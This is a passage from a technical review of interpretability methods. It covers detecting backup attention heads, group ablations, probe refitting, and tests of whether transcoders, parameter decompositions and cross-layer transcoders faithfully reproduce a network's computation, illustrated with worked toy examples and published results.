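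The paper proves that measurements of the intact network can fail to identify a backup. Its construction amounts to an output of q + (1 − q)b, where q is 1 when the primary set is present and 0 when it is removed. The backup b and another component, n, both have an activation of 1, but n does not appear in the formula. While q is 1, the formula multiplies b by zero, so b and n both have zero gradient and zero ablation effect. Any score computed only from activation, gradient and ablation effect must therefore rank them equally. After the primary set is removed, ablating b lowers the output from 1 to 0, while ablating n still changes nothing.

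This proof applies to a perfectly dormant backup and to scores that describe one component at a time. It does not rule out finding backups by other means, such as reading the weights. Real backups may also be easier to detect than the one in the proof. In GPT-2 Small, the eight heads already contributed 0.57 to the right name's lead in the intact network, and their contribution rose to 1.68 after the name movers were removed.

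The main experiment tested whether the procedure could recover those eight heads from the 141 candidates. The scores below give the probability that a randomly chosen backup head ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup head, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Ranking method | Score |
|---|---|
| Best method using only the intact network | 0.665 |
| Size of effect after removing the name movers | 0.758 |
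| Growth in effect (conditional co-ablation) | 0.941 |
| Change in direct effect on the two names' logits | 0.971 |

Most of the improvement in score comes from comparing the two states. However, the test favors methods of this kind, because Wang and colleagues chose the eight heads by their direct influence after the same ablation. The method in the last row is close to their original procedure and scores highest, but it requires knowing which two names to compare.

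A control experiment suggests that ablating the name movers did not expose these heads merely by doing enough damage. From 5,000 random sets of three heads, the experimenters selected the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth and in the damage they caused. Using each of these as the primary set gave an average score of 0.40, no better than guessing.

Another experiment tested whether the eight top-ranked heads produced the repair. After removing the name movers, the experimenters held these heads at their intact outputs so that they could not respond. The right name's lead fell by 0.90, compared with 0.27 when random heads were held. Other results are less clear. Adding the eight heads to a circuit without backups reduced its incompleteness from 0.47 to 0.24, but heads chosen only by their effect after the ablation reduced it to 0.18. When the experimenters ablated the selected heads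 along with the name movers, the right name's lead differed by 0.99 from its value with the known backups ablated. Random heads came almost as close, at 1.24, although they matched the full output distribution much less well.

The evidence beyond this circuit is weaker. Across 12 tests on four kinds of mechanism, growth in effect agreed with a separate measure of repair in 11, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. In eight other models, the selected heads completed a copying circuit better than random heads did, but they beat the next most obvious copying heads in only five of the eight.

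A component with a high score may also be a counterweight rather than a dormant backup, because a counterweight's effect can grow too when the component it opposes is removed. Varying the strength of the ablation could distinguish the two.

### Ablating groups

A researcher without a primary set can ablate a whole group and compare the result with single ablations. Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026) did this in *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, using models that take images and text. They showed the models recolored objects, such as a blue strawberry, and asked what color the object usually is. They kept the examples that a model answered correctly from memory ("red"), identified the heads that supported those answers, and ablated those heads to see whether the answer flipped to the color in the picture.

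In Qwen-VL 7B, ablating all 21 of these heads flipped 68.4% of the answers, while ablating the most influential single head flipped 9.4%. Of the examples that the group flipped, 85.5% could not be flipped by ablating any one head. In PaliGemma 3B, that share was only 35.3%, and ablating just one of its eight heads flipped 58.7% of answers. A study that ablated heads one at a time would have judged their importance fairly accurately in PaliGemma but badly underestimated it in Qwen-VL.

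Lietzow and colleagues attribute the difference to redundancy, but flip rates cannot establish that. If "red" leads "blue" by 3 points and five heads each add 1 point to that lead, removing any one head leaves a lead of 2 and removing all five flips the answer, even though no head replaces another. Single ablations in the study reduced the lead by 0.2 to 1.7 points, so at least part of the group effect may be the sum of the individual effects.

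Comparing the joint loss with the sum of the single losses is more informative. For max(a, b), the joint loss is 1 and the sum is 0. For a + b, both are 2. For min(a, b), the joint loss is 1 and the sum is 2. Hidden backups therefore make the joint loss larger than the sum. In GPT-2 Small, *Conditional Co-Ablation* found that removing the name movers and backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

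*Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (Kendiukhov, 2026) studies Geneformer, a transformer trained on gene activity in single cells. Kendiukhov ablated every combination of features within each of eight sets of three sparse autoencoder features. The joint effect was about 0.74 of the summed effects for pairs and 0.59 for triplets. By the same arithmetic as above, an AND gate produces a joint loss below the sum, and an OR gate produces one above it. Kendiukhov instead interprets the result as redundancy, and as evidence against gates that need several features at once. The joint effect exceeded the sum in only 7 of 5,000 measurements, so the data are better evidence that these features rarely become more important when another is removed.

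### Searching again after deleting a circuit

Another approach is to find a circuit, delete it and run the same search on what remains. Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026) used this approach in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* to study how four models distinguish living from non-living things. For example, "The bridge was inspected by the" should be followed by a person, while "The bridge was flooded by the" should be followed by something like a storm. Their search estimates each connection's importance from gradients averaged over a path between the two prompts. In each model, they kept the smallest circuit that restored at least 85% of the difference between the prompts.

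After they deleted this circuit, the best replacement the search found restored less than 0.05% of the difference in every model. They also tried deleting only the 20 most important connections, in case removing the full circuit had also destroyed the backup. The best replacement then restored between 2% and 6%.

This is good evidence that no strong, compact backup takes over automatically. Ablating those 20 connections removed more than 90% of the effect in each model, whereas GPT-2 Small lost only 5% of its performance without its name movers. Punzo and colleagues acknowledge that a backup could still exist but be spread over many more connections, or require different data or a different objective to find. A backup could also go undetected if it depends on the connection from the input to the first MLP layer, which was among the most important, because deleting that connection would disable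 both routes.

When a repeated search finds another circuit, the two may not be separate mechanisms. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for a simple copying task from five models, using prompts with common or rare tokens. The circuits differed even between repeated runs under the same conditions, yet they largely worked on one another's prompts. The researchers' explanation is that many connections can each be removed individually without much effect, so which ones remain after pruning can depend on small differences in the data. A connection's absence from one circuit is therefore weak evidence that the network does not use it. Makou and colleagues suggest keeping the connections that appear in most runs. This gives a more stable circuit but could discard alternatives that each appear in only a few runs.

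### Refitting a probe after removing a direction

The same problem can occur within a single layer. A probe is a simple classifier trained to read some quantity from a layer's activations. A linear probe reads it along a direction in the activation space, and researchers often delete that direction to test whether the model still performs its task. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows that the quantity usually remains in the activations after the deletion.

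Suppose a layer stores y twice, as (y, y), and a probe reads the first copy. Deleting the direction the probe reads leaves (0, y). That probe then fails, but a newly trained one can read y from the second copy. The model's performance collapses if later layers use the first copy and doesn't change if they use the second. Neither result shows whether the model needs y, because y was still available in the second copy.

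Jiang trained small networks on tasks such as tracking whether a sequence contains an odd or even number of ones. After Jiang fitted a probe and deleted its direction from the network, a refitted probe came within 0.02 of the original accuracy in 58 of 60 cases. Jiang then kept fitting probes and deleting their directions until new probes did no better than chance or 100 directions had been deleted. Deleting many directions can damage a network whatever they contain, so Jiang deleted the same number of random directions as a control.

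On the odd-or-even task and a second task, tracking a sequence of reorderings, deleting one direction had reduced performance by at most 4.9%. Repeated deletion reduced it by between 78% and 98% in nine of ten combinations of task and network type, while deleting random directions reduced it by less than 4%. These representations had seemed irrelevant because the first deletion was incomplete. In one network, though, the model still solved the task after 23 deletions, when new probes performed no better than chance.

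The method removes only what a linear probe can detect, so the information may survive in another form. Removal is also harder to complete in larger models. In pretrained models with 130 and 160 million parameters, only 4 of 16 attempts reduced the probe to chance accuracy by removing at most 256 directions. Refitting the probe is still a low-compute check to run before interpreting a single deletion.

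### The cost of searching and what a failed search leaves open

GPT-2 Small's 144 heads form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triplets, and the number of possible sets doubles with each additional head. Models have far more features than heads. Kendiukhov needed 17.7 hours to ablate 4,065 features from one layer individually. At that speed, testing every pair of those features would take about four years.

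Conditional co-ablation avoids this computation because the researcher supplies the primary set. For 141 candidates it needs 284 evaluations, which took under six seconds on GPT-2 Small. The same calculation for the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B took six minutes. Researchers without a primary set can use the weights to choose which groups to try. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, grouped heads by how closely the directions one head writes to match the directions another reads from. Ablating one such group destroyed 94.7% of the model's ability to copy patterns from its prompt. This large loss confirms that the group matters, but not that its heads compensate for one another.

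A completeness test may not reveal missing components if it removes the wrong sets of heads. The 26-head circuit in GPT-2 Small has about 67 million subsets of heads, too many to test, and it had passed the test on random sets and on whole roles. Wang and colleagues then built sets one head at a time, choosing each head to widen the gap between circuit and model. The gap reached 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference. These sets mixed heads from several roles, so researchers would have been unlikely to try them otherwise. Even with its eight backup heads, the circuit was still missing something that the model could use.

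## Testing whether a replacement model relies on errors in other layers

The substitutes in a replacement model can compensate for each other's errors, just as later layers can compensate for an ablation. One way to detect this is to run the same substitutes both individually among the original layers and all together, with or without each other's errors in their inputs. A substitute that computes the same thing as the layer it replaces should do well in every setting.

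### The three protocols

Bushnaq and colleagues compare three ways of running a replacement model, described below for a model with one transcoder per MLP layer.

1. Run the original network on text that the transcoders did not see in training. Record its loss, and save the residual stream that enters each MLP layer.
2. For the single-layer test, replace one MLP layer with its transcoder, leave every other layer alone and record the loss. Repeat this for each layer and take the average.
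3. For the clean-input test, replace all the MLP layers at once but feed each transcoder the saved stream from the original run, so that no transcoder reads another's errors.
4. For the error-propagating test, replace all the MLP layers at once and let each transcoder read whatever the earlier layers have produced, errors included.
5. Subtract the original network's loss from each result and compare the three increases.

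The loss here is cross-entropy, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token, so a lower loss means better predictions.

If every transcoder returned exactly what its MLP layer returns, the stream would be unchanged, every transcoder would receive its usual input, and all three tests would give the original loss. Real transcoders make errors, but if these are small and unrelated, the clean-input and error-propagating scores should be close. The single-layer score should be lower because it includes only one layer's error.

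A small example shows what happens when the errors are related. The stream starts at 1. The first MLP layer adds three times what it reads, which makes 4, and the second adds what it reads, which makes 8. If the first transcoder adds only what it reads, the stream is 2 instead of 4, and the second transcoder has to add 6 to reach 8. If researchers train the second transcoder under error propagation, it reads 2 and learns to add three times what it reads. If they train it on clean inputs, it reads 4 and learns to add 1.5 times what it reads. The table gives the final outputs, all of which should be 8.

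| Second transcoder | First layer replaced | Second layer replaced | Both, clean-input | Both, error-propagating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triples its input | 4 | 16 | 14 | 8 |
| Multiplies its input by 1.5 | 4 | 10 | 8 | 5 |

Each pair of transcoders is correct only in the test that matches its training. The second row also shows that errors can cancel without any transcoder reading them. The first transcoder adds 2 too little, the second adds 2 too much, and the residual stream sums the two. The earlier example with 2x and 3h had no residual stream, so its errors could not cancel this way.

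The single-layer test is the best one for finding a bad transcoder, because there is no other transcoder to cancel its error. However, the original layers after it still respond and may offset part of the error, just as they offset part of an ablation. The single-layer test also doesn't show how errors build up. The clean-input test exposes corrections that depend on reading an earlier error, but it can miss fixed errors in opposite directions. The error-propagating test shows how the replacement model behaves when run, including any build-up of errors, but transcoders trained under error propagation can pass it by correcting each other.

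Good scores on all three tests are much stronger evidence than a good score on one. But all three measure only the output, so a transcoder that memorized the answer to a common input, as in Olah's toy network, would still pass them.

Published scores often come from only one of these settings. *DifFRACT* (2026) replaces all 32 MLP layers of an image generator at once, without corrections, because small errors in each layer could compound across the network's depth and its four generation steps. This is a good test of whether errors accumulate, but it can't show whether the layers correct each other. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports that a replacement for a 0.6-billion-parameter model chose the same top token as the original 98.7% of the time. The paper concludes that poor transcoders cannot explain its failure to find a certain kind of circuit at that size. The agreement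 makes that explanation less likely but does not rule it out, because transcoders can reach the same token by a different route.

Ameisen and colleagues reported a much lower agreement of 50% for their cross-layer transcoder, but they used a harder test. They trained the transcoder only on the original model's activations, then ran it on the replacement model's activations, so it could not learn to correct errors passed on by earlier replaced layers.

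### Transcoders and parameter decomposition in a four-layer model

Bushnaq and colleagues ran all three tests to compare transcoders with their own method, a form of parameter decomposition. They used a small language model they had trained, with four layers and 67 million parameters. Its cross-entropy on held-out text is 2.71.

Parameter decomposition splits a layer's own weight matrices into a sum of simple matrices, called subcomponents, rather than training a new function to imitate the layer. Each subcomponent reads the input along one direction and writes along one direction. A second network, trained alongside, gives every subcomponent a causal importance between 0 and 1 for each token. The researcher keeps the important subcomponents and masks the rest, multiplying them by a number below 1, or by 0 to switch them off. Training favors decompositions in which few subcomponents are important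 and masking the others changes the final output little. In this model, the method split 24 matrices into 38,912 subcomponents. About 10,000 were ever important, with an average of 205 important per token.

The first comparison used transcoders trained in the standard way, to match each MLP layer's output. With the same number of active parts, these transcoders raised the loss more than the decomposition did. The comparison was arguably unfair, because the decomposition had been trained to match the final output. The researchers therefore trained new transcoders to match the final output too. They trained some with clean inputs, some under error propagation and some with only one layer replaced at a time, allowing 8, 16 or 32 active features per layer. They then ran all three tests on every model.

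| Model | Test | Rise in cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoders trained on clean inputs | Clean-input | 0.18 at best |
| Transcoders trained on clean inputs | Error-propagating | 2.9 to 3.5 |
| Transcoders trained under error propagation | Error-propagating | 0.32 at best |
| Transcoders trained under error propagation | Clean-input | 1.6 to 2.2 |
| Transcoders trained one layer at a time | Single-layer | 0.13 to 0.19 |
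| Transcoders trained one layer at a time | All four layers together | 0.56 to 0.99 |
| Parameter decomposition | Each of the three | 0.32 to 0.42 |

These figures are for per-layer transcoders, but cross-layer transcoders showed the same pattern. A rise of 2.9 means that the typical probability of the correct token fell by a factor of about 18. Even the better scores are not small, since the original model's loss was 0.31 above its final value after only 8% of its training compute.

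Loss recovery, a common way of reporting such results, can make them look better. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes this measure, which compares the replacement with both the original model and a model in which the same parts have been ablated. If ablating all the MLP layers raised the loss by 5, a replacement that raised it by 0.32 would score 94%. The survey treats loss recovery as a measure of how complete an explanation is and has separate tests for whether the explanation identifies the right causes.

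The clearest evidence of unfaithfulness is that transcoders trained under error propagation scored 1.6 to 2.2 when given clean inputs. The original MLP layers receive clean inputs, so a transcoder that approximated its layer should have handled them well. Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that these transcoders had learned to account for both the MLP layer's computation and the systematic errors of earlier transcoders.

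The opposite failure is harder to interpret. A better explanation than unfamiliar inputs is that joint training allowed each layer to make larger errors, as long as the errors cancelled in the sum, as in the second row of the two-layer example. The jointly trained transcoders were trained only on clean inputs, so they might have failed under error propagation because inputs with errors were unfamiliar. But the transcoders trained one layer at a time were also trained only on clean inputs, and their loss rose by at most 0.99 when all four ran together, so unfamiliar inputs alone are unlikely to explain a rise of 2.9 or more. Measuring how far each transcoder's output was from its own MLP layer's output would directly test whether joint training led to larger errors.

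A transcoder can also mishandle earlier errors without having learned to compensate for them, because it may give the right output on clean inputs but respond wrongly when an input changes slightly. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* measured this response in Gemma 3 4B by comparing each transcoder's Jacobian with that of the MLP layer. The Jacobian is the table of how much every output changes with every input. Most of the agreement came from transcoder features that closely copied a single neuron of the original layer. The other features agreed much less, although they helped to reconstruct the layer's output.

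Parameter decomposition was the only method with similar scores in all three tests, but it did not score best in every test. With 16 active features per layer, transcoders trained and tested on clean inputs raised the loss by 0.23, compared with 0.42 for the decomposition. Bushnaq and colleagues consider this gap an expected result of faithfulness, because a model trained to compensate for one pattern of errors should do better on that pattern than a model that has not learned to compensate. This is plausible because the transcoders did much worse in the other tests. But a worse score is not itself a sign of faithfulness, and some of the 0.42 may be the decomposition's own error.

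They give two reasons for its stability. One is that the masked model is still made from the original weights and has the original architecture, so it performs part of the original computation instead of imitating it. The other is that training involved masking random subsets of the weight matrices, which had already exposed the decomposition to situations like those in the tests. The transcoders' training had no such variety, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of decomposing weights from the benefit of varied training.

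The study also used only one small model, and a deeper network would have more layers in which errors could build up or cancel. It does not show that the transcoders researchers normally use for circuit tracing compensate in this way, because those are trained to match each layer's output. The result is a reason to distrust transcoders trained together on the final output alone.

### Replacing some of the layers

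The three protocols replace either one layer or all of them. In *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) tested some of the many combinations in between. They studied what changes inside a model when further training teaches it to reason at length before answering. In each layer of their replacement model, the MLP from before that training runs alongside a small transcoder, the adapter, which supplies what the training changed. All other parts come from the reasoning model.

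Training rewarded the adapters for matching the model's final output as well as its internal activations, so later adapters could have learned to correct the errors of earlier ones. To check, the researchers put adapter layers into the first k layers, the last k layers or a single layer of the 28-layer reasoning model. For each k, they measured the KL divergence between the original model's predictions and the mixed model's, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart.

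Divergence fell steadily as adapters replaced fewer layers, and no partial replacement did worse than the full one. In a larger, 64-layer model, every partial replacement did better than the full one. The researchers take this as a sign that each adapter approximates its own layer independently and does not rely on later adapters to correct its errors.

The two-layer example shows why the pattern supports this conclusion. With the transcoder that triples its input, replacing both layers gives the correct output of 8, but replacing only one gives 4 or 16, because the transcoders' errors cancel only when both layers are replaced. If the adapters had depended on each other this heavily, divergence would have risen at some point as the researchers put original layers back.

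The test also detected a fault that comparing activations would have missed. In one run, Hu and colleagues omitted a part of training that sends activations from one model through the remaining layers of the other. The adapter model's activations still matched the original's closely, but divergence increased in the partial replacements, especially when adapters replaced the final layers.

However, the test can miss compensation if other errors are larger. Suppose two replaced layers each make one token's logit 2 too high. The first also makes another token's logit 1 too high, and the second makes it 1 too low. If we use the sum of squared errors as a simple substitute for divergence, replacing either layer alone gives a score of 4 + 1 = 5, and replacing both gives 16 + 0 = 16. The score is lower with fewer replacements, so the replacement model passes the test even though the errors on the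 second token cancel. Averaging over many prompts can also hide compensation if errors cancel on a few prompts and add up on the rest. A researcher who wants to explain one behavior should therefore run the test on prompts that show that behavior and score the tokens that matter for it.

The three series also cover fewer than 90 of the roughly 268 million possible combinations of original and replaced layers in a 28-layer model. A large cancellation between two neighboring layers would probably still show up as a dip in divergence when the second layer was replaced as well as the first. A smaller cancellation, or one involving several scattered layers, might not be visible.

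The adapters also had less to reproduce than ordinary transcoders. Even without adapters, the model with the older MLP layers chose the same top token as the reasoning model 71.5% of the time. The test result is good evidence that these adapters do not compensate heavily for each other, but it covers only the changes made by the extra training. Transcoders that reproduce whole MLP layers have larger errors that other transcoders could compensate for.

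### Joint damage and separate damage

A related measure uses the size of the damage as well as its order. Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *ReSAE*, call it overinteraction. If Δ(S) is the rise in cross-entropy when a set of layers S is replaced together, then

overinteraction = Δ(S) − the sum of the rises from replacing each layer in S alone.

A value of zero means the joint damage equals the sum of the layers' separate scores. A positive value means the joint damage is greater than that sum, and a negative value means it is smaller. In the two-layer example, if damage is the distance from 8, the transcoder that triples its input has an overinteraction of 0 − (4 + 8) = −12 under error propagation.

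Poduval and colleagues measured this for sparse autoencoders at four layers of Pythia-1.4B. Each autoencoder replaces the whole residual stream at its layer, not just the output of one MLP layer. Under error propagation, ordinary autoencoders had large negative values, especially when few features were active.

The negative overinteraction more likely comes from the autoencoders losing the same information than from compensation. The researchers trained each autoencoder separately, so none could have learned to correct another. The residual stream carries most of its content from layer to layer, so two autoencoders can drop the same detail. If they do, each does 1 unit of damage alone and the two together still do 1 unit, which gives an overinteraction of −1.

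Results from the new method in *ReSAE* support this explanation. The method trains each later autoencoder only on the part of the stream that a linear formula cannot predict from the previous selected layer, so the autoencoders share less content. With 80 or more active features, overinteraction was much closer to zero.

Negative overinteraction is therefore a reason to look further, but it doesn't prove compensation. One useful check compares the damage from replacing all the layers with the largest damage from replacing any one of them. If the layers only lose the same information, replacing them all should do at least as much harm as replacing the worst one. If it does less, some errors must be cancelling.

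In the four-layer model, transcoders trained one layer at a time each raised the loss by an average of 0.13 to 0.19. By the same calculation, running all four together should raise it by about 0.52 to 0.76 if their effects add up. The measured rise was 0.56 to 0.99, so most of it is the sum of the four separate increases.

In parameter decomposition, masking a single layer raised the loss by at least 0.32 on average. If these increases simply added up, masking four layers would raise it by at least 1.28, but the measured rise was no more than 0.42, so overinteraction is −0.86 or lower. This may be harmless, because when only one layer is masked, normally irrelevant subcomponents in later layers can react to its error, and masking all the layers switches them off. But the scores alone do not rule out errors that cancel. A perfect replacement would score similarly in all three tests, but an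 imperfect one with independent errors would not.

*ReSAE* reports that its new autoencoders raised Gemma-2-9B's loss by only 0.026 to 0.058 with clean inputs but by 0.743 to 1.093 under error propagation. The researchers had trained these autoencoders one at a time, so a large gap between the two tests does not by itself show that layers learned to compensate. The clean-input test is also very lenient for ordinary autoencoders that replace the whole stream. The last autoencoder overwrites the stream with its reconstruction of the original activations, which erases every earlier error. The result is then the single-layer score of the last replaced layer, so the test can't detect compensation.

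### Matches obtained by adding the error back

The local replacement model that Ameisen and colleagues build for a single prompt matches the original model's output exactly because it includes corrections called error terms. Each error term is an MLP layer's true output minus the transcoder's reconstruction of it. Adding the error term to the reconstruction gives the true output however bad the reconstruction is, so the exact match is not evidence of faithfulness.

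In the two-layer example, the first transcoder adds 1 where the original layer adds 3, so its error term is 2. The second transcoder then reads 4, as the original layer would, and triples it, adding 12. The original second layer adds 4, so the error term is −8. The final output is 1 + 1 + 2 + 12 − 8 = 8. Two transcoders that always returned zero would also give 8, with error terms of 3 and 4.

Changing the stream shows that the replacement works differently from the original, because the error terms stay fixed at their values on the unchanged prompt. If a researcher adds 1 to the stream between the two layers, the original network's output rises from 8 to 10. The local replacement model's output rises from 8 to 12, because its second transcoder still triples its input.

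Although the match is uninformative, the sizes of the error terms reveal the compensation that could not be seen in the error-propagating output. The error terms of 2 and −8 are large compared with the true outputs of 3 and 4. A researcher should therefore report how much of an explanation depends on error terms. *circuit-tracer*, an open-source tool for drawing circuits made of transcoder features, shows the error terms as separate nodes in its diagrams. Ameisen and colleagues calculate what share of the influence on the output comes from the prompt's tokens through features; the rest comes from error terms. For one example prompt, the share was 0.61 with a cross-layer transcoder and 0.37 with per-layer transcoders.

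A high share means the features account for much of the output, but they could still do so through the wrong steps. When run without error terms, larger cross-layer transcoders matched the original model's top token more often than smaller ones. But when Ameisen and colleagues perturbed the local replacement models, the effects several layers later differed more in size from the original model's when the transcoders were larger. They suspect the cause is normalization, which the local model holds fixed.

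## When a replacement model skips steps that the network performs

A replacement model can reproduce the output of every layer but compute it through different steps than the network does. Cross-layer transcoders are prone to this because a feature that reads the residual stream at an early layer can write directly to the outputs of all later MLP layers. If the network computes B from A and then C from B, a cross-layer transcoder can compute both B and C from A. Every reconstruction may be exact, with no errors that need to cancel, so single-layer, clean-input and error-propagating tests can all miss the difference.

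### Matching every layer by a shorter route

Ameisen and colleagues train a cross-layer transcoder to reconstruct the output of each MLP layer L as

reconstruction at L = sum over layers K ≤ L of D(K→L) a(K).

Here a(K) lists the activations of the features that read the stream at layer K, and D(K→L) holds the vectors that those features write to layer L. The reconstruction of layer 10 can use features that read what layers 1 to 9 wrote, but features at layer 1 can also produce all of it.

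This weakens Olah's comparison with sorting programs, because the comparison assumes that transcoders replace a model one step at a time, with a single nonlinear operation between each state of the residual stream and the next. A cross-layer transcoder has to match the same states, but it doesn't have to compute each one from the previous one. It is more like a program that uses the original list to look up all the intermediate states.

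Researchers accept this risk because the long-range writes make circuits much easier to read. Networks often strengthen the same feature over several layers, and per-layer transcoders represent this as a chain of near-duplicates. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues found a path of seven Copenhagen features with per-layer transcoders. The cross-layer transcoder reduced this path to features in layer 1. The average path from input to output was 3.7 steps long with per-layer transcoders and 2.3 with the cross-layer transcoder.

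Some of what disappeared may have been real computation. The per-layer graph also shows Copenhagen features activating a Denmark feature, and the two kinds of feature then reinforcing each other. The cross-layer graph shows none of these interactions. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that if they occur in the original model, the cross-layer transcoder is unfaithful to it.

### A Boolean network with a known route

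Nobody knows the true route by which a language model computes its output, so *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* starts with a tiny network whose weights the researchers set by hand. The network computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), which is true when a differs from b and c differs from d. Each input is +1 for true or −1 for false.

The network has two MLP layers and a residual stream. The first layer has four neurons:

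- e = ReLU(a − b − 1)
- f = ReLU(b − a − 1)
- g = ReLU(c − d − 1)
- h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

ReLU leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into 0. If a = 1 and b = −1, then e = 1 and f = 0. If a = b, both are 0. So e + f is 1 when the first XOR is true, and g + h does the same for the second. The second layer has one neuron:

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1).

It outputs 1 when both XORs are true and 0 otherwise. Each of the nine values has its own direction in the stream, so no two interfere.

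The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder on all 16 possible inputs, with 32 features available at each layer. With enough sparsity pressure, it reconstructed both layers perfectly using only eight features, all in the first layer. Four of them corresponded to the four input combinations that make the expression true, and wrote the correct values for both layers at once. The other four detected that one of the XORs was false and cancelled the unwanted writes.

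A simplified lookup, written by hand, shows why one step is enough. Keep e, f, g and h for the first layer's output, and replace the second-layer neuron with four features that read the original inputs:

i = ReLU(a − b + c − d − 3) + ReLU(a − b − c + d − 3) + ReLU(b − a + c − d − 3) + ReLU(b − a − c + d − 3).

For a = 1, b = −1, c = 1 and d = −1, the first term is 4 − 3 = 1 and the others are 0. Each of the other true combinations activates one of the other terms, and all 12 false combinations give 0. The answer is always right, but it never depends on e, f, g or h.

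To expose the difference, the researchers cut the link between the two layers, so that the second layer could no longer read what the first had written. On the input just given, the results are:

| Condition | Original network | One-step lookup |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 1 | 1 |
| Second layer cannot read e, f, g or h | 0 | 1 |

Deleting the second-layer neuron would be a less informative test than cutting the link between the two layers. Deletion also removes the answer in the original network, but it would do some damage even if the two layers were contributing to one feature in parallel (cross-layer superposition). In that case, a cross-layer transcoder should merge the contributions into a single feature. Cutting the link leaves parallel contributions intact and breaks only a computation in which the second layer uses the first layer's result.

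The cut is easy here because e, f, g and h have their own directions. In a language model, the same directions may carry other information that the later layer needs, so a cut could do unrelated damage. A backup mechanism could also preserve the output after the cut, making a two-step computation look parallel.

As a control, the researchers trained per-layer transcoders on the same network. The second transcoder recovered the true second step, reading only e, f, g and h and activating only when the expression was true. It could have skipped the step too, since the residual stream still carries a, b, c and d at that point.

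### Why the training objective allows it

Training rewards a cross-layer transcoder for reconstructing accurately and for using few active features. Neither reward depends on preserving intermediate steps. Some transcoders keep a fixed number of the most active features, and each feature counts once toward that number no matter how many later layers it writes to.

Ameisen and colleagues instead use a penalty that also takes account of how strongly each feature writes. For one feature on one input, it is

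λ tanh(c × ‖W‖ × activation),

where λ and c are constants and ‖W‖ is the length of all the feature's write vectors joined end to end. If a feature writes a vector of length 1 to each of n layers, the joined vector has length √n, not n. The tanh function makes extra writes cheaper still, because it flattens out as it approaches 1.

Suppose that λ, c and the activation are all 1. A feature that writes to one layer then has a penalty of tanh(1) = 0.76, and one that writes equally to four layers has a penalty of tanh(2) = 0.96. Four separate features that each write to one of those layers have a total penalty of 3.05. An early feature that is already active can therefore replace later ones with little added penalty.

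Shallow computations usually need many more features than deep ones. If the Boolean network checked ten XORs instead of two, the true route would need 21 neurons, while a lookup with one feature for each true combination would need 2¹⁰ = 1,024. The transcoder's size limits this kind of shortcut more than the penalty does, because the penalty applies only to active features and a lookup activates few features on any one input. The researchers accept that such lookups may be impractical for more complicated computations.

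The Boolean network is better evidence that the objective permits the shortcut than that the objective favors it. The cross-layer and per-layer transcoders that the researchers examined in most detail both averaged about two active features per input, so the shortcut didn't reduce the number of active features. The argument that the objective rewards the shortcut relies more on the penalty itself and on what happens in language models.

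### Evidence from language models

If cross-layer transcoders move computation into early features, more features should be active in early layers than in later ones. A test on GPT-2 Small used 10,000 features per layer, with a target of about 12 to 15 active features per layer. In the cross-layer transcoder, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers. Per-layer transcoders trained jointly on the same activations had similar numbers of active features in every layer, so the imbalance is unlikely to come from the activations or from joint training.

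The imbalance in GPT-2 Small may not be universal. In a 2025 review of circuit tracing with contributors from five organizations, Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath report that one team saw the opposite trend in cross-layer transcoders. The number of active features generally rose through the network, then dropped sharply in the last few layers. That team selected active features by a different method, so the imbalance may depend on how researchers train the transcoder.

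A second experiment used existing transcoders for Gemma 2 2B, a 26-layer model. For several dozen prompts, the researchers drew attribution graphs, which show how strongly each feature influences others and the output. They then added up the positive influences that started in each layer, from the first layer to the last. The running total grew roughly in proportion to depth with per-layer transcoders, but nearly all of it came from the first two layers with the cross-layer transcoder.

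This result is only weak evidence that the transcoder skipped a step, because the concentration would look much the same if it had merged repeated work. An influence in a cross-layer graph combines everything a feature writes at the layers in between. If a network computes a feature early and then only strengthens it, a faithful cross-layer transcoder should still attribute the feature entirely to the early layer.

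*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* compares the features of two open cross-layer transcoders with the network's original neurons. Features that wrote a larger share of their output to later layers resembled individual neurons less, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93. The paper calls this preliminary evidence that the cross-layer writes are unfaithful. But a real feature spread over many neurons would not closely resemble any one of them either.

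### Two accounts of a software license

The most concrete example is Gemma 2 2B's completion of the MIT License, a standard software license it has memorized. After "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", it predicts "sell". The researchers asked whether the model uses general knowledge of grammar to predict this word or only recalls the text.

Per-layer transcoders suggested that the model both recites and uses the tense of the preceding verbs. One group of late features promoted forms of "sell", including "sold" and "selling". Another responded to lists of present-tense verbs and promoted more verbs in that tense. Together they made "sell" almost certain. In the cross-layer graph, the researchers found no counterpart to the present-tense group. A feature promoting "sell" and another that fired at the commas in the list connected mainly to features in the first two layers. Those early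 features represented particular tokens or were active on most text. Someone who saw only this graph would conclude that the model was just reciting.

The present-tense features also fired on text other than the license. The researchers generated 20 prompts containing lists of present-tense verbs, and the features fired where expected in 11 of them and in none of 20 controls. Pushing the features in the opposite direction changed the prediction from "sell" to "selling". On an invented license, the same intervention moved predictions toward words such as "publishing" and "licensing".

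These interventions show that the directions affect the model's behavior, so the per-layer features are unlikely to be meaningless, but they do not show that the model computes those features when it produces "sell". The researchers accept that the cross-layer account could be right and that the intermediate structure could be an artifact of the per-layer transcoders, much as a transcoder learned a feature that was not present in Olah's absolute-value network.

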